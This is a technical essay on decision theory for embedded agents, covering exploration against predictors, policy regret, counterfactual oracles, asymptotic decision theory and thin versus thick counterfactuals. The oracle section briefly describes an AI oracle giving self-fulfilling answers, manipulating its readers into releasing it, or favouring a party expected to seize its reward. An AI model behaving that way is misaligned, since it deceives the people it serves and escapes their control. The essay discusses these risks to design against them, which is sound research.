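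The predictor doesn't need an exact copy of the agent, which no other computer around could run if the agent is bigger than all of them. If the predictor guesses the agent's exploring choice correctly with probability c, then choosing R adds 99 × (2c − 1) to the expected fine, which exceeds 0.05 once c is above about 50.03%. A dualistic agent can rule out such a predictor because, by assumption, nothing in its environment has access to anything except its actions, but an embedded agent can only judge how likely one is.

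Simulating the agent has no effect unless somebody acts on the result, but that person need not be hostile. Bell and colleagues mention people who would like to watch a cat video but don't, because they know their recommendations would soon be full of cats. The system loses a view in the real world because of what it would do in a world where the person watched.

Whether R is the wrong choice also depends on how one evaluates it. Someone who favours taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem can argue that once the bits have come out as "explore", the ordinary world isn't real, nobody will collect the fine, and R yields 5 more. Choosing L then makes sense only to an agent that still cares about the average over both worlds. But before the bits come out, even an agent that would choose R has a reason to care about that average, and it would pay up to 98.95 to bind itself to L. So the procedure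 is, at least, not reflectively stable in this environment.

### Matching pennies and the twins

The two games that Garrabrant used to argue against Gurkenglas contain the same kind of dependence, but without a fine. In matching pennies, Omega picks whichever side the agent is less likely to pick, so whether the agent wins in a world where it randomly picks heads depends on how often it would have picked tails.

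If the agent picks heads with probability p = 0.3, for example, Omega picks heads, so the agent wins in the simulated worlds where it picks heads and loses in those where it picks tails. The agent therefore raises p. The same happens at every p below 1/2. Extrapolating these payoffs in a straight line gives a payoff of 1 at p = 1, but the agent would actually get 0 there, because Omega switches to tails once p reaches 1/2. After the switch, the agent wins only in the worlds where it picks tails, so it lowers p again.

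Gurkenglas's solution treats each value of p as a separate action. Whether this works depends on what Omega responds to. Suppose the agent flips a hidden fair coin to choose between p = 0 and p = 1. If Omega sees the chosen p, it beats the agent every time. If it sees only the overall probability of heads, which is 1/2, the agent wins half the time. Garrabrant objected that the agent would have to know which of these cases it faces before it could apply the solution.

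The other game has no predictor. A checker pays identical twins nothing unless they take the same bill. If the twins have separate private bits, then when one explores, the other is almost certainly acting normally, doing what the exploring twin would have done if its bits had not made it explore. The checker is then in effect comparing what an agent does in its exploring world with what it does in its ordinary one.

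Suppose both twins normally take the 5 and explore 1% of the time, picking a bill at random. When a twin explores, its expected payoff is 0.995 × $5, or about $4.98, if it picks the 5, and 0.005 × $10 = $0.05 if it picks the 10. Both learn to keep taking the 5. If they shared their random bits, they would always explore together and pick the same bill, so they would find that the 10 pays $10 and switch to it. Private random bits therefore keep the twins at $5, although the agent needs them against Omega.

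In the version with proofs, Löb's theorem leads both twins to take the 5. Gurkenglas replied that if each twin has a probability ε of deviating, they can't prove they will act alike, only that they will agree with probability 1 − 2ε + 2ε². Garrabrant suggested having the agent respond to conflicting proofs by taking an action on which they disagree, much like the chicken rule, or giving it a proof system that can't prove what it will do. He didn't know how to build such a system except by starting from the chicken rule. The example was meant to show that Gurkenglas's proposal relies on a separation between agent and environment that somebody has tacitly introduced, perhaps wrongly.

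### Regret when the adversary reacts

The usual measure of success in learning theory has a related problem. In a *bandit* problem, a player picks an action on each of T rounds and sees the resulting loss, which is between 0 and 1, but not the losses the other actions would have produced. An adversary sets the losses. With an *oblivious* adversary, the loss on each round depends only on the player's action in that round, while with an *adaptive* adversary it can also depend on the player's earlier actions.

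*Regret* is how much more the player lost than it would have lost by always taking the best single action. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, argue that the standard definition stops making sense if the adversary is adaptive. Let X₁, …, X_T be the player's actions and fₜ the loss function on round t. In both definitions below, y is the single action used for comparison, and E is the average over the player's random choices:

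Ordinary regret: E[Σ fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ)] − min over y of E[Σ fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ₋₁, y)]

Policy regret: E[Σ fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ)] − min over y of Σ fₜ(y, …, y)

Ordinary regret replaces the player's action in each round with y but keeps the adversary's reactions to what the player actually did. Those reactions would stay the same only if the adversary never noticed the player playing y. An exploring agent makes much the same comparison when it tries an action that nobody expected. *Policy regret* includes the adversary's reactions to y from the start. The two definitions agree for oblivious adversaries, which don't react to the player's actions.

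Ordinary regret and policy regret rank agents differently in the earlier game, where the agent keeps the bill it takes and also gets up to $100 for being predicted to take the 5. An agent that always takes the 10, and is expected to, gets $10 a day. Its ordinary regret is zero, because secretly taking the 5 would pay only $5. An agent that always takes the 5 gets $105 a day, but its ordinary regret is $5 a day because secretly taking the 10 would pay $110. Policy regret is zero for the agent that takes the 5 and $95 a day for the one that takes the 10.

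*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) describes ordinary regret as having no natural interpretation against an adaptive adversary. Arora and colleagues point out that an algorithm can keep its regret low just by "learning how to make its competitors look bad". In their example, the algorithm finds an action to which the adversary always responds by setting every loss to 1 on the next round. If the algorithm repeats this action forever, it loses almost every round but has almost no regret, because every alternative would have lost as well.

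No algorithm can guarantee low policy regret against every adaptive adversary. To prove this, Arora and colleagues take an action y that the algorithm picks on round 1 with probability p > 0. The adversary assigns no loss on round 1. On every later round, it assigns a loss of 1 if the player's first action was y and 0 otherwise. Over T rounds, the player's expected loss is p(T − 1), while a player that always took some other action would lose nothing. With two actions, one of them has a probability of at least 1/2, so over 1,000 rounds the adversary can cause an expected loss of at least 499.5. The player's ordinary regret is zero because nothing it does after the first round changes its losses.

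This adversary is a trap, like the off switch, and it responds to what the player really did. Another of their adversaries comes closer to Garrabrant's worry. EXP3, a popular bandit algorithm, keeps a probability for each action. The adversary does the same calculation and sets each action's loss equal to the probability that EXP3 gives that action. EXP3 ends up choosing evenly among the actions, so with two actions it loses about 1/2 per round. If a player stuck to either action, its average loss would shrink towards zero.

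There is also a positive result for adversaries with limited memory. If the loss depends only on the current action and the last m actions, the player can divide the rounds into blocks and repeat one action throughout each block. Its learning algorithm then treats each block as a single round, with the block's average loss as the loss for that round. Actions from earlier blocks affect the loss in at most the first m rounds of a block, and after that the loss depends only on the repeated action.

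With blocks of the right length and k actions, EXP3's policy regret is at most about (m + 1)(7k log k)^(1/3) · T^(2/3). For two actions (k = 2), a memory of one round (m = 1) and a million rounds (T = 1,000,000), the blocks last about 47 rounds and the bound is about 43,000, or 0.043 per round. The player doesn't need to know m to choose the block length. Arora and colleagues leave open whether the blocks are necessary and how close the bound is to the best possible.

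Blocks also help in the prediction game if the predictor looks only at recent behaviour. Suppose the predictor sets the probability of taking the 5 to the share of the last ten days on which the agent took it. Suppose also that the agent repeats each choice for 100 days. A block of 5s that follows a block of 10s averages $99.50 a day, and a block of 10s that follows a block of 5s averages $15.50. The agent therefore learns to take the 5, whereas an agent that compared single days would learn to take the 10.

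*On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence* (2008) has a more general result of this kind. For any countable class of *value-stable* environments (roughly, ones where the agent can recover from its mistakes), a single policy eventually does as well as possible in all of them. However, Arora and colleagues say the algorithm is intractable.

The parallel with other possible worlds is limited. In the bandit setting, two players that take the same actions suffer the same losses. *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* proves that this fails when the environment can simulate the agent. Two agents can behave identically in every situation they could reach and still receive different rewards, because the rewards depend on what each would do after an action that neither ever takes. If an agent repeats its actions for longer,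 the adversary may stop responding to the agent's earlier actions, but this doesn't change what the agent would do in a situation it never reaches. The positive result also needs many rounds, and Garrabrant's agent draws its bits only once.

### The oracle that nobody reads

A designer can sometimes ensure that the no-interference condition holds. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) defines an *oracle* as an AI system that can only answer questions. Its answers may still change what they describe. If everyone trusts an oracle that forecasts a fall in a company's share price, people sell and the price falls. An oracle rewarded for accuracy therefore has an incentive to give self-fulfilling answers, and a very capable one might manipulate its readers into releasing it.

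Their *counterfactual oracle* earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer. For a question about some quantity F, such as a share price in three months, it works like this:

1. The oracle gives an answer o.
2. With a small probability there is an *erasure*. Nobody sees o, and an automatic system waits until F is known and then rewards the oracle according to how close o was.
3. If there is no erasure, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read o.

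With a score such as −(F − o)², the oracle's best answer o is the expected value of F given an erasure. Nobody reads o after an erasure, so o can't influence F in that case. The oracle also gains nothing by manipulating its readers, because it gets no reward when anyone reads its answer.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If the prediction was erased, a company's profit was a fixed number. If people read it, the profit was 70% of that number plus 60% of the prediction. For example, a company with a fixed profit of 6 made 7.8 when people read a prediction of 6. The network's error fell to zero in the erased cases but not in the others. This is the intended behaviour, since the oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer. If the network had learned from the cases that people read, it would have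 moved towards this company's self-fulfilling prediction of 10.5, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

Erasure plays roughly the same role for the oracle as exploration does for Garrabrant's agent, since both are rare events that provide all the data for the common case. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents the design as two linked copies of the world, one where people read the answer and one where they don't, and only the second affects the reward. In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), erasures happen only in the model that the oracle uses for planning, so its exploration is simulated instead of real.

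A second oracle can break the arrangement. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn users not to ask another oracle the same question after an erasure. If the first oracle predicts that they will, it will predict what happens when people read the second oracle's answer, but the users wanted to know what would happen if nobody read either answer.

Their profit rule shows how much this can matter. Suppose two identical oracles predict the profit of the company that would have made 6, each has its own 1% chance of an erasure, and people read whichever answer remains. When the first oracle's answer is erased, there is a 99% chance that people read the second's. If both oracles give the same answer o, and each is accurate about the cases in which its own answer is erased, then

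o = 0.99 × (4.2 + 0.6 × o) + 0.01 × 6,

so o is about 10.4. The self-fulfilling prediction is almost completely back, even though neither oracle ever earns anything for an answer that people read. If the same random draw erased both answers together, each oracle would again predict 6.

A commenter on *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* pointed out that this can happen without any user breaking a rule. Several groups might build oracles to forecast the stock market without knowing about one another, and each oracle would then learn from cases in which people had read the others' answers. The commenter proposed that everyone use the same random number generator in the same way, which requires coordination.

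The post adds that an oracle might predict that a hostile party will take control of its reward, and might give answers that suit that party. Another commenter objected that the scoring system is a physical object, so whether the oracle can influence it depends on how well the designers isolate it. The condition therefore holds only to the extent that the designers can control who else makes predictions and who can access the scores.

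### Replies to the objection

*Musings on Exploration* argues about Troll Bridge that nobody should demand optimal behaviour on a problem that violates an assumption on which good performance depends. The same reply fits the adversary that punishes the first action, because no algorithm can guarantee low policy regret against it. It fits Tempting Button less well, because the very simple rule "never push" earns 0.5 a turn there without the no-interference condition, which is required only by the method of judging each world separately.

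It might also be enough that such environments are rare. In the example with the fine, the predictor would have to be very rare, because choosing R gains only 0.05, so L is better on average if the predictor exists with a probability above roughly 1 in 2,000. But if the agent has no reason to think this predictor more likely than one that fines agents for choosing L, the two possibilities cancel out and it can go by what it sees in the exploring world. This is a good answer to invented predictors, but a weaker one when others have a known interest in what the agent would do. For example, an interviewer hiring a security guard will turn down applicants who would steal, but has no reason to turn down those who wouldn't.

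The agent also doesn't have to assume the condition everywhere. Bell and colleagues think that Newcomblike effects are common wherever AI systems deal with other agents, but a self-driving car could still trust its simulations of braking distances and not those of how other drivers respond to its habits. This seems to be how people manage, and it is probably the most useful reply in practice. The agent still has to know which simulations to trust. If the situation repeats, it can vary its action probabilities and see whether the payoff of each action changes. But in matching pennies, the payoff for heads falls from 1 to 0 when p reaches 1/2, so an agent that had tried only smaller values of p would wrongly conclude that nothing was responding to it.

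An agent can also make its behaviour in other worlds easier to predict. *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* proposes a "reality check", in which the agent checks whether it would have taken the past actions in its memory. If it wouldn't have, it repeats one fixed action forever. Its real history always passes the check, so its real behaviour stays the same. But a simulated copy with an impossible history just repeats the fixed action, so rewards that depend on that copy become easy to learn. In experiments, the check seemed to help some standard learning algorithms. It can't help with Tempting Button or the fine, because the agent could really have seen a button, and its bits could have come out as "explore".

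The most thorough reply is to have the agent choose a whole policy, including what it does when it explores. It would then compare the averages in the last column of the table and choose L. Its possible worlds would no longer need to be independent, because each average already includes the effects of one world on another. However, the agent would have many more options to choose from, and it would have to predict correctly how everyone would respond to each. With two actions and 20 situations, there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, policies. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* gives policy-dependent environments as a reason to evaluate policies more directly, and describes a working agent for small problems with a single state and finitely many outcomes.

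Even a whole policy may not include everything about an agent that the environment depends on. In another game in *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning*, the environment runs a copy of the agent with half its learning rate, which controls how strongly it adjusts to new experience. The environment rewards the agent whenever the two act alike. Two programs can follow the same policy but behave differently when run at half their learning rates, so this environment can give them different rewards.

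## Worlds in which a simpler version of the agent acted

An agent has no room to simulate itself exactly, but it can simulate weaker versions of itself. It can work out what those versions did and what outcomes they got, and use the results to choose its own action.

### A series of stronger and stronger agents

Agents built on logical inductors already learn from what simpler versions of themselves did. For such an agent, a "day" is an amount of computation. The day-n agent uses the beliefs that its inductor has reached by step n, and it makes the day-n decision once. The agent on day n + 1 is slightly stronger and has its own decision to make. What earlier agents did is a fact about computations, and the inductor that Garrabrant and colleagues built assigns probabilities to the outputs of long computations. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer later developed a more general theory of agents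 that face decision problems repeatedly and can't perform every relevant calculation, in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023).

A commenter on *Musings on Exploration* pointed out that most of the exploration an agent learns from is therefore done by similar but simpler agents. This means exploration can inform even a decision that the agent makes only once. For example, an agent with a brain of size 10¹⁰⁰⁰ that faces the five-and-ten problem once can learn how the payoff depends on the action by simulating an agent with a brain of size 10⁹⁹⁹ facing the same problem.

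Learning from other agents also spreads the risk of exploring. If 1,000 separate agents explore 1% of the time and each make one decision in which one of the two actions is an off switch, about five switch themselves off by exploring, and the rest can learn from the ones before them. This doesn't help if the agents are successive states of one machine, because no later states run after one presses the switch. The post's author agreed that an agent could learn faster from others, but replied that it would explore just as much, since the standard design still requires infinitely many exploration steps.

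A commenter on Nisan Stiennon's post *An environment for studying counterfactuals* called exploration in one-off decisions a hack. On this view, exploring makes sense when the agent will face the same choice again and can use what it learns, but a good decision theory shouldn't need random actions just to make its counterfactuals well defined. It should rely on the agent's ordinary uncertainty about what it will do before it has finished thinking. Someone replied, agreeing that exploration is a hack but arguing that the question of which counterfactuals are right is separate and would remain with any other source of uncertainty.

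### When the lessons carry over

A stronger agent can learn from what happened to a weaker one only if the rest of the world responds to both in the same way. This condition is hard to meet in *Agent Simulates Predictor*, a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can think for longer than the predictor. Let p be the probability that an earlier stage of the agent's own inductor assigns to "the agent takes one box". The agent gets $1,000,000 × p, plus $1,000 if it takes both boxes. An agent that reliably takes one box gets about $1,000,000, and one that reliably takes both gets about $1,000.

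Ordinary exploration fails here for the same reason it fails in Garrabrant's prediction game. The predictor can't foresee the exploration, so the agent learns to take both boxes and loses the million.

Suppose that a single predictor, with a fixed budget of a million steps of computation, plays against every agent in the series, and that only something stronger than an agent can predict that agent's exploration. The predictor can then predict when an agent with fewer than a million steps will explore, so when such an agent explores, taking one box pays $1,000,000 and taking both pays $1,000. It can't predict exploration by agents with more than a million steps, so when they explore, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking one.

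An agent with a billion steps can look at either group. The stronger group is more like the agent itself, but it shows only what happens when an action surprises the predictor. If the predictor can work out that the billion-step agent copies whatever succeeded for the weak ones, the agent does better to learn from the weak ones. So similarity in strength is not enough to make another agent a good guide. What matters is whether the predictor knew as much about the weaker agent's exploration as it knows about the stronger agent's deliberate choice. (Predictable exploration relies on the same point when it has an early stage of the inductor do the exploring.)

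### Scoring traders on what earlier agents did

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen proposed a scheme that learns from earlier agents without conditioning on an action at all. In an ordinary inductor, a trader bets on sentences such as "the agent takes the 10 and gets $10". In Benson-Tilsen's version, each trader receives a possible action as an input and returns the bets it would make if the agent took that action. The agent then does the following:

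1. It works out which action each earlier agent took.
2. It gains or loses each trader money according to the bets that the trader made for those actions. Bets made for any other action don't count.
3. For the current decision, it gives the traders each available action in turn, which produces a separate set of prices for each.
4. It uses each set of prices to calculate an expected payoff and takes the action with the highest.

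This avoids dividing by zero, because the traders return an output for any action they receive. The usual guarantee that no efficient trader can exploit the prices still holds for the actions that agents really took, even if the trader is given information about which actions those were.

The prices for all other actions have no such guarantee. In the five-and-ten problem, a rich trader can still underprice the 10 without losing money, as long as every agent takes the 5. Benson-Tilsen thought the scheme probably suffers from spurious counterfactuals and offered it as a natural baseline.

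What the scheme learns in Agent Simulates Predictor depends on these untested predictions. Suppose the earlier agents all took one box. If the traders' prices put the value of taking both at zero, the agent keeps taking one box and earns $1,000,000, though for a bad reason. If the prices put it at $1,001,000, the agent takes both. The predictor didn't expect this, so the agent gets about $1,001,000 the first time, and the traders who predicted that payoff gain money. Later agents also take both, and their payoffs fall as the predictor learns to expect it. Forcing the agents to explore would test both predictions, but only for actions the predictor doesn't expect.

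### Learning the function from agents to payoffs

A second approach has the agent guess the function it lacks. *Asymptotic decision theory*, or ADT, dates from late 2016, and *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* gives a revised account of it. An *embedder* is a function, possibly a random one, that takes an agent's strategy as input and returns a payoff. It is a hypothesis about how the world would treat whoever was in the agent's position. The agent starts with a finite list of embedders and a finite list of strategies, such as "always take one box". It decides as follows:

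1. For each embedder, the agent asks its inductor what payoff to expect if the agent itself were plugged in, and what payoff to expect in reality. If the two differ by more than a small tolerance, it rejects the embedder. The tolerance shrinks towards zero over time.
2. For each remaining embedder, it finds the strategy with the highest expected payoff when plugged in.
3. It picks the embedder for which that highest payoff is largest, and does what the strategy says.

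The choice in step 3 is deliberately optimistic. If an embedder overstates what the agent can get, the agent will get less than it expected, and the embedder will start to fail the test in step 1. Pessimistic errors don't persist as they do with conditional bets, because an embedder is a definite function. The inductor can learn by calculation what the embedder returns for a strategy, even if the agent never uses that strategy, so ADT doesn't need exploration.

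Two embedders for Agent Simulates Predictor illustrate this. The first puts the strategy into both the agent's position and the prediction. The second changes only the action and keeps the prediction at the actual value of p.

| Strategy | Embedder that changes the prediction too | Embedder that keeps the prediction fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Always take one box | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 × p |
| Always take both | $1,000 | $1,000,000 × p + $1,000 |

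According to the writeup, ADT will always take one box if it learns to use the first embedder. But the second embedder also passes the test, since it gives the right payoff for the agent's actual action. If p is 1, it returns $1,001,000 for taking both boxes, which is more than the first embedder's $1,000,000.

A rough calculation suggests that this does little harm. Say the agent uses the second embedder a fraction q of the time, and the predictor can't tell when. Then p = 1 − q, and the second embedder looks better only while

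1,000,000 × (1 − q) + 1,000 > 1,000,000,

that is, while q is below 0.001. The agent should settle near that point, taking both boxes about once in 1,000 decisions and earning about $999,000 on average.

ADT also treats each decision separately, so it can't plan a sequence of actions. And it needs a finite list of embedders. Suppose a button gives the agent an electric shock every time it is pressed. An infinite list could include an embedder on which the shocks stop after one press, another on which they stop after two, and so on. After any number of shocks, there is still an embedder that fits the evidence and on which the next press has a good outcome, so the agent presses the button forever. One suggested remedy is to penalise more complicated embedders, as some algorithms for infinite bandit problems do.

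The original paper on ADT also included a theorem that the agent does at least as well as every strategy on its list, but the writeup shows that the theorem is false. In one counterexample, the agent and its opponent get 1 if they make the same move, and the opponent moves with the same probabilities as the agent. Always choosing the first move earns 1, and so does always choosing the second. Because these strategies are equally good, the original version of ADT mixes them evenly and earns only 0.5 on average.

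The other counterexample is worse, because the agent's beliefs about the untaken action are all true and still lead it to choose badly. Omega predicts which of two boxes the agent will take and puts $1,000 in the other. One box is shiny, which makes it worth an extra $10. With an embedder that changes the action but not the prediction, the agent correctly learns that it would have got $1,000 from the box it didn't take. So it keeps wanting to switch, takes each box about half the time, and earns about $5 on average. A strategy of always taking the plain box would earn about $500, because Omega predicts what the agent will do, not what that strategy would do.

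### A game of chicken against itself

In a game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. In the writeup's version, swerving earns 0.8. Going straight earns 1 if the other driver swerves and 0 if they crash. Both drivers are the same ADT agent, and they may also follow a random number generator that outputs "swerve" 90% of the time.

People set ADT aside for some time because they thought it would always crash in this game. Their argument used an embedder called the *spoofer*, in which the opponent adapts to whatever strategy is plugged in. If the strategy is always to go straight, the opponent learns to swerve, so going straight looks best. According to the writeup, however, if both agents actually went straight, they would keep crashing while the spoofer kept showing the opponent swerving, so the spoofer would fail the test against reality.

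In the discussion that followed, one of ADT's inventors described a spoofer that passes the test no matter how often the agents crash. The spoofer is an embedder defined to be the real game when the agent plugs itself in, and to treat other agents differently even if they always make the same moves. The original version of ADT excluded such embedders by requiring that agents with nearly the same behaviour get nearly the same payoff. So whether ADT crashes may depend on which embedders its designer allows.

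The writeup's own counterexample needs only two embedders. The *copy* embedder puts the chosen strategy in both cars. The best strategy there is to swerve 90% of the time, which earns

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.81.

The *delusion* embedder puts the chosen strategy in one car and the real ADT agent in the other. If the real agent relied on the copy embedder, it would swerve 90% of the time, and going straight would earn 0.9 under the delusion embedder. The agent therefore begins to use the delusion embedder as well. Once it does so 10% of the time, the other driver swerves with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and both embedders return 0.81, so the agent has no reason to favour either.

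But both drivers run the same calculation, so they switch embedders together. In the 10% of cases where the delusion embedder makes one driver go straight, the other does too, and they crash. The average payoff is 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729, although both embedders give 0.81.

### A second test, and what it costs

*When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* (2018) proposes a second test to catch this kind of error. The agent compares the payoff that an embedder returns for its best strategy with the payoff the embedder returns for the agent itself, given that the agent has chosen to rely on that embedder. The first payoff is calculated by treating the action as an intervention, as in CDT, and the second by treating it as evidence, as in EDT. The agent multiplies the difference by the probability that it chooses that embedder, and rejects the embedder if the result is above the tolerance. It does this because expectations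 conditional on unlikely events are unreliable, so a large difference should count for little if the agent hardly ever chooses that embedder.

In the game of chicken, the copy embedder gives 0.81 for both figures and passes. For the delusion embedder, the first figure is 0.81 but the second is 0, because both drivers go straight when the agent relies on it. The embedder therefore fails once the tolerance drops below 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.081. After that, the agent can rely on it only less and less often, and the average payoff approaches 0.81.

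This version also makes the test against reality stricter by applying it separately for each embedder the agent might choose. The post proves a theorem for this version. Suppose some embedder on the list passes both tests in the long run. Suppose also that the inductor's expectations about the real payoff, and about the payoff of that embedder's best strategy, are right on average over time. Then the agent has *sublinear regret* relative to that strategy, meaning that its average shortfall goes to zero.

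The second test limits the theorem to problems that are not Newcomblike, at least as the embedder represents them. In Agent Simulates Predictor, the embedder that keeps the prediction fixed always passes, since the agent's choice of embedder gives it no new information about p. If this embedder is on the list and the theorem's other conditions hold, the agent must do about as well as one that takes both boxes at the same p. It falls $1,000 short each time it takes one box, so it can take one box on only a vanishing share of occasions. The predictor learns this, p goes to zero, and the agent ends up with about $1,000. The repair that prevents crashes in chicken therefore loses the agent almost all of the million dollars that the unrepaired version would have kept.

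A commenter on *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* similarly objected that matching the best strategy according to the true embedder isn't a very high standard, because that strategy may be to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The commenter also knew of no case in which the improved ADT beats an ordinary agent that uses the inductor's conditional expectations and explores. Those expectations form an embedder that always passes both tests. Any other embedder that passes can differ from them only on actions it doesn't recommend, so the agent gains nothing by adding it.

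Extending the theorem to a list that grows over time is difficult. The tolerance would have to shrink faster as the list got longer, but if it shrank too fast, even the true embedder would fail the test against reality. The post's author didn't know what rate was safe, and suspected it might be too slow for any program to compute.

### Early ignorance and later knowledge

Another approach keeps conditional expectations but takes some of them from a weaker version of the agent. In *logical counterfactuals and differential privacy*, Stiennon has an early stage of the inductor decide whether to explore, as in predictable exploration. When the later agent is nearly certain it won't take some action, it uses the early stage's expected payoff conditional on exploring into that action.

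This works in the Agent Simulates Predictor problem. The early stage knows that the predictor will foresee any exploration, so it values taking both boxes as exploration at $1,000. The later agent adopts this value and takes one box.

The trouble is that the early stage is also ignorant of things the later agent should use. Suppose taking both boxes pays an extra $1,000,000 if some fact X is true. The agent knows whether X is true, but to the early stage and the predictor it is a coin toss. The agent should take both boxes if X is true and one box otherwise. The predictor can work out this rule but not X, so p is 1/2. If X is false, taking one box pays $500,000. But the early stage values taking both at

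$1,000 + 1/2 × $1,000,000 = $501,000,

so the agent wrongly takes both.

In the repaired version, the early stage computes one expectation if X is true and another if it is false. The later agent then weights these by what it knows about X. If X is false, taking both boxes is now worth only $1,000, so the agent takes one box. If X is true, taking both pays $500,000 + $1,000 + $1,000,000 = $1,501,000, while the early stage values taking one box at $1,000,000, so the agent takes both.

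This is valid only if the early stage judges X to be independent of the action. Otherwise, using X would give the agent back the knowledge of its own action that it was trying to avoid, so the post constructs a substitute, Y, which should contain as much of the information in X as possible while remaining independent of the action. This resembles *differential privacy*, which concerns publishing useful facts about a group without revealing any one member's data.

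The post then states a theorem that, with some logical inductor, an agent like this does at least as well as any agent that always takes the same action. The proof gives one trader a large budget and has it bid up the probability of the best action. Like Garrabrant's argument with a rich trader, this shows only that an inductor can have this property, and leaves open whether a typical one does.

Stiennon later added a note that the definition doesn't quite work. The construction maximises how much Y reveals about X to someone who already knows the action, while the theorem and examples need Y to reveal as much as possible about X by itself. He also wrote that much depended on the choice of X, and that it isn't enough for X to contain plenty of information.

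### Thin and thick counterfactuals

A coin toss shows why the difference matters. In *counterfactuals thick and thin*, Nisan imagines guessing heads and seeing the coin land tails. If he had guessed tails, the obvious answer is that the coin would still have landed tails, which holds the coin fixed and changes the guess. But one could instead hold fixed that the guess doesn't match the coin, in which case it would have landed heads.

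This is silly, but the probabilities don't rule it out. If the coin is fair, whether the guess matches it is independent of the guess, just as the coin is. Someone who knows the guess can also work out how the coin landed from whether the two match. So by the measure used in the differential-privacy post, whether they match is as good a choice for Y as the coin itself, even though it reveals nothing about the coin to someone who doesn't know the guess. In the problem with the extra million, an agent that made this mistake could know that X was false and still value taking both boxes at $1,001,000, as if X were true.

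Nisan calls any such choice a *thin counterfactual*. It specifies something independent of the action to hold fixed and a rule for calculating everything else from that and the action. A *thick* concept also gives a reason to prefer one choice over the others. Causal models provide such a reason for the coin, but he said nobody had formalised a thick concept for uncertainty about logic, where a logical inductor supplies only joint probabilities.

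A commenter suggested holding the simpler of two facts fixed, but then noticed that which fact is simpler depends on which concepts one treats as basic. Someone who started with "guess" and "match" would have to define the coin's result in terms of them. Another commenter thought that for a real coin the question is about physics, since saying "heads" might slightly disturb the toss.

### Choosing a counterfactual by its payoff

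*An environment for studying counterfactuals* describes a test of how well an agent makes this choice. The agent sees an observation that may let it tell whether it is about to explore. It also receives a *prior*, an accurate joint distribution over observations, actions and payoffs that takes its own behaviour into account. Because the agent uses a prior that depends on the agent itself, the construction needs a fixed point, which a later version gets from reflective oracles. The agent reports an expected payoff for every action, and the environment takes the action with the highest reported payoff, except when the agent explores.

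An agent does well if it earns a lot and its expectation for the action it takes is accurate. Its expectations for the other actions matter only because they influence which action it chooses. An agent that ignores the observation can condition on any action, because under its prior it might still explore, but it doesn't use what it has seen. If the agent fully updates on the observation, it may learn that it isn't exploring, and then some actions again have probability zero, so it can't condition on them.

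Suppose the $10 bill is counterfeit half the time. On ordinary days, the agent sees a red light if the bill is genuine and a blue light if it isn't. On days when it explores by taking the $10, it sees green in one case and yellow in the other, but doesn't know which is which. If it pairs red with green and blue with yellow, it can use the results from green days to estimate the value of taking the $10 on red days, and the results from yellow days to do the same for blue days. This pairing is a thin counterfactual, and so is the opposite one, which pairs red with yellow and blue with green.

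Stiennon's agent for this environment uses the pairing with the highest expected payoff under the prior. If green goes with genuine bills, the reverse pairing makes the 10 look good on blue days, when it is worthless. But if the agent acts on this, its losses become part of the prior too. Suppose it takes the 10 through exploration with probability 0.5%. If it also deliberately takes the counterfeit 10 on about 0.5% of blue days, the two kinds of case get equal weight. The 10's expected value under the reverse pairing is then only $5, so the agent gains nothing by preferring it to the $5 bill. As in ADT, acting on an optimistic error corrects it.

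He proves that if the agent explores with probability ε and payoffs have a maximum, then when it doesn't explore, its expectation for the action it takes is off by at most 4√ε times the maximum payoff, with probability at least 1 − √ε. For ε = 0.0001, the error is below 4% of the maximum at least 99% of the time. His second theorem is that the agent earns as much as any agent could in this environment. In the proof he treats the expectations for chosen actions as exact, so it is safer to read the result as holding up to a margin that shrinks with ε.

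In the version with these theorems, the payoff depends only on the action and a hidden state, which excludes predictors that respond to the agent's habits. Agent Simulates Predictor fits this version only if the prediction is part of the hidden state. Taking both boxes would then pay $1,000 more in every state, so the agent would take both.

Troll Bridge doesn't fit either, because the troll's response depends on why the agent crossed. Stiennon hadn't worked out the details, but he thinks an agent could perhaps solve the problem by exploring at every stage of its inductor. If the troll blows up the bridge only when the agent explores at stage n, a slightly weaker version of the agent that explores at stage n − 1 gets across, and the stronger one can learn from it that crossing is safe.

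## Worlds in which the agent observed something else

In the fourth kind of counterfactual world, the agent acts differently because it observed something different. An *observation counterfactual* is a claim about what would have happened if the agent had observed something else. Such claims can affect a decision even when the agent knows exactly what each of its actions would cause.

### A card worth hiding

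Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with a card game. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be High or Low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states a probability p that the card is High. Alice loses p² dollars whichever card she has, so she wants Bob to think it is Low. Bob loses p² dollars if the card is Low and (1 − p)² if it is High. If his real degree of belief in High is q, he expects to lose

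q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²,

which is smallest at p = q, so he does best by being honest. He can't see Alice's face, but he is good at working out how she thinks.

Alice will play only once, and she has drawn a Low card. If she shows it, Bob says p = 0 and she loses nothing, which is the best possible result. But if she is the kind of player who shows a Low card, Bob can infer a High card from her silence. She has four policies to choose from:

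| Alice's policy | Loss with a Low card | Loss with a High card | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show either card | $0 | $1 | 50¢ |
| Show only a Low card | $0 | $1 | 50¢ |
| Show only a High card | $0 | $1 | 50¢ |
| Show neither | 25¢ | 25¢ | 25¢ |

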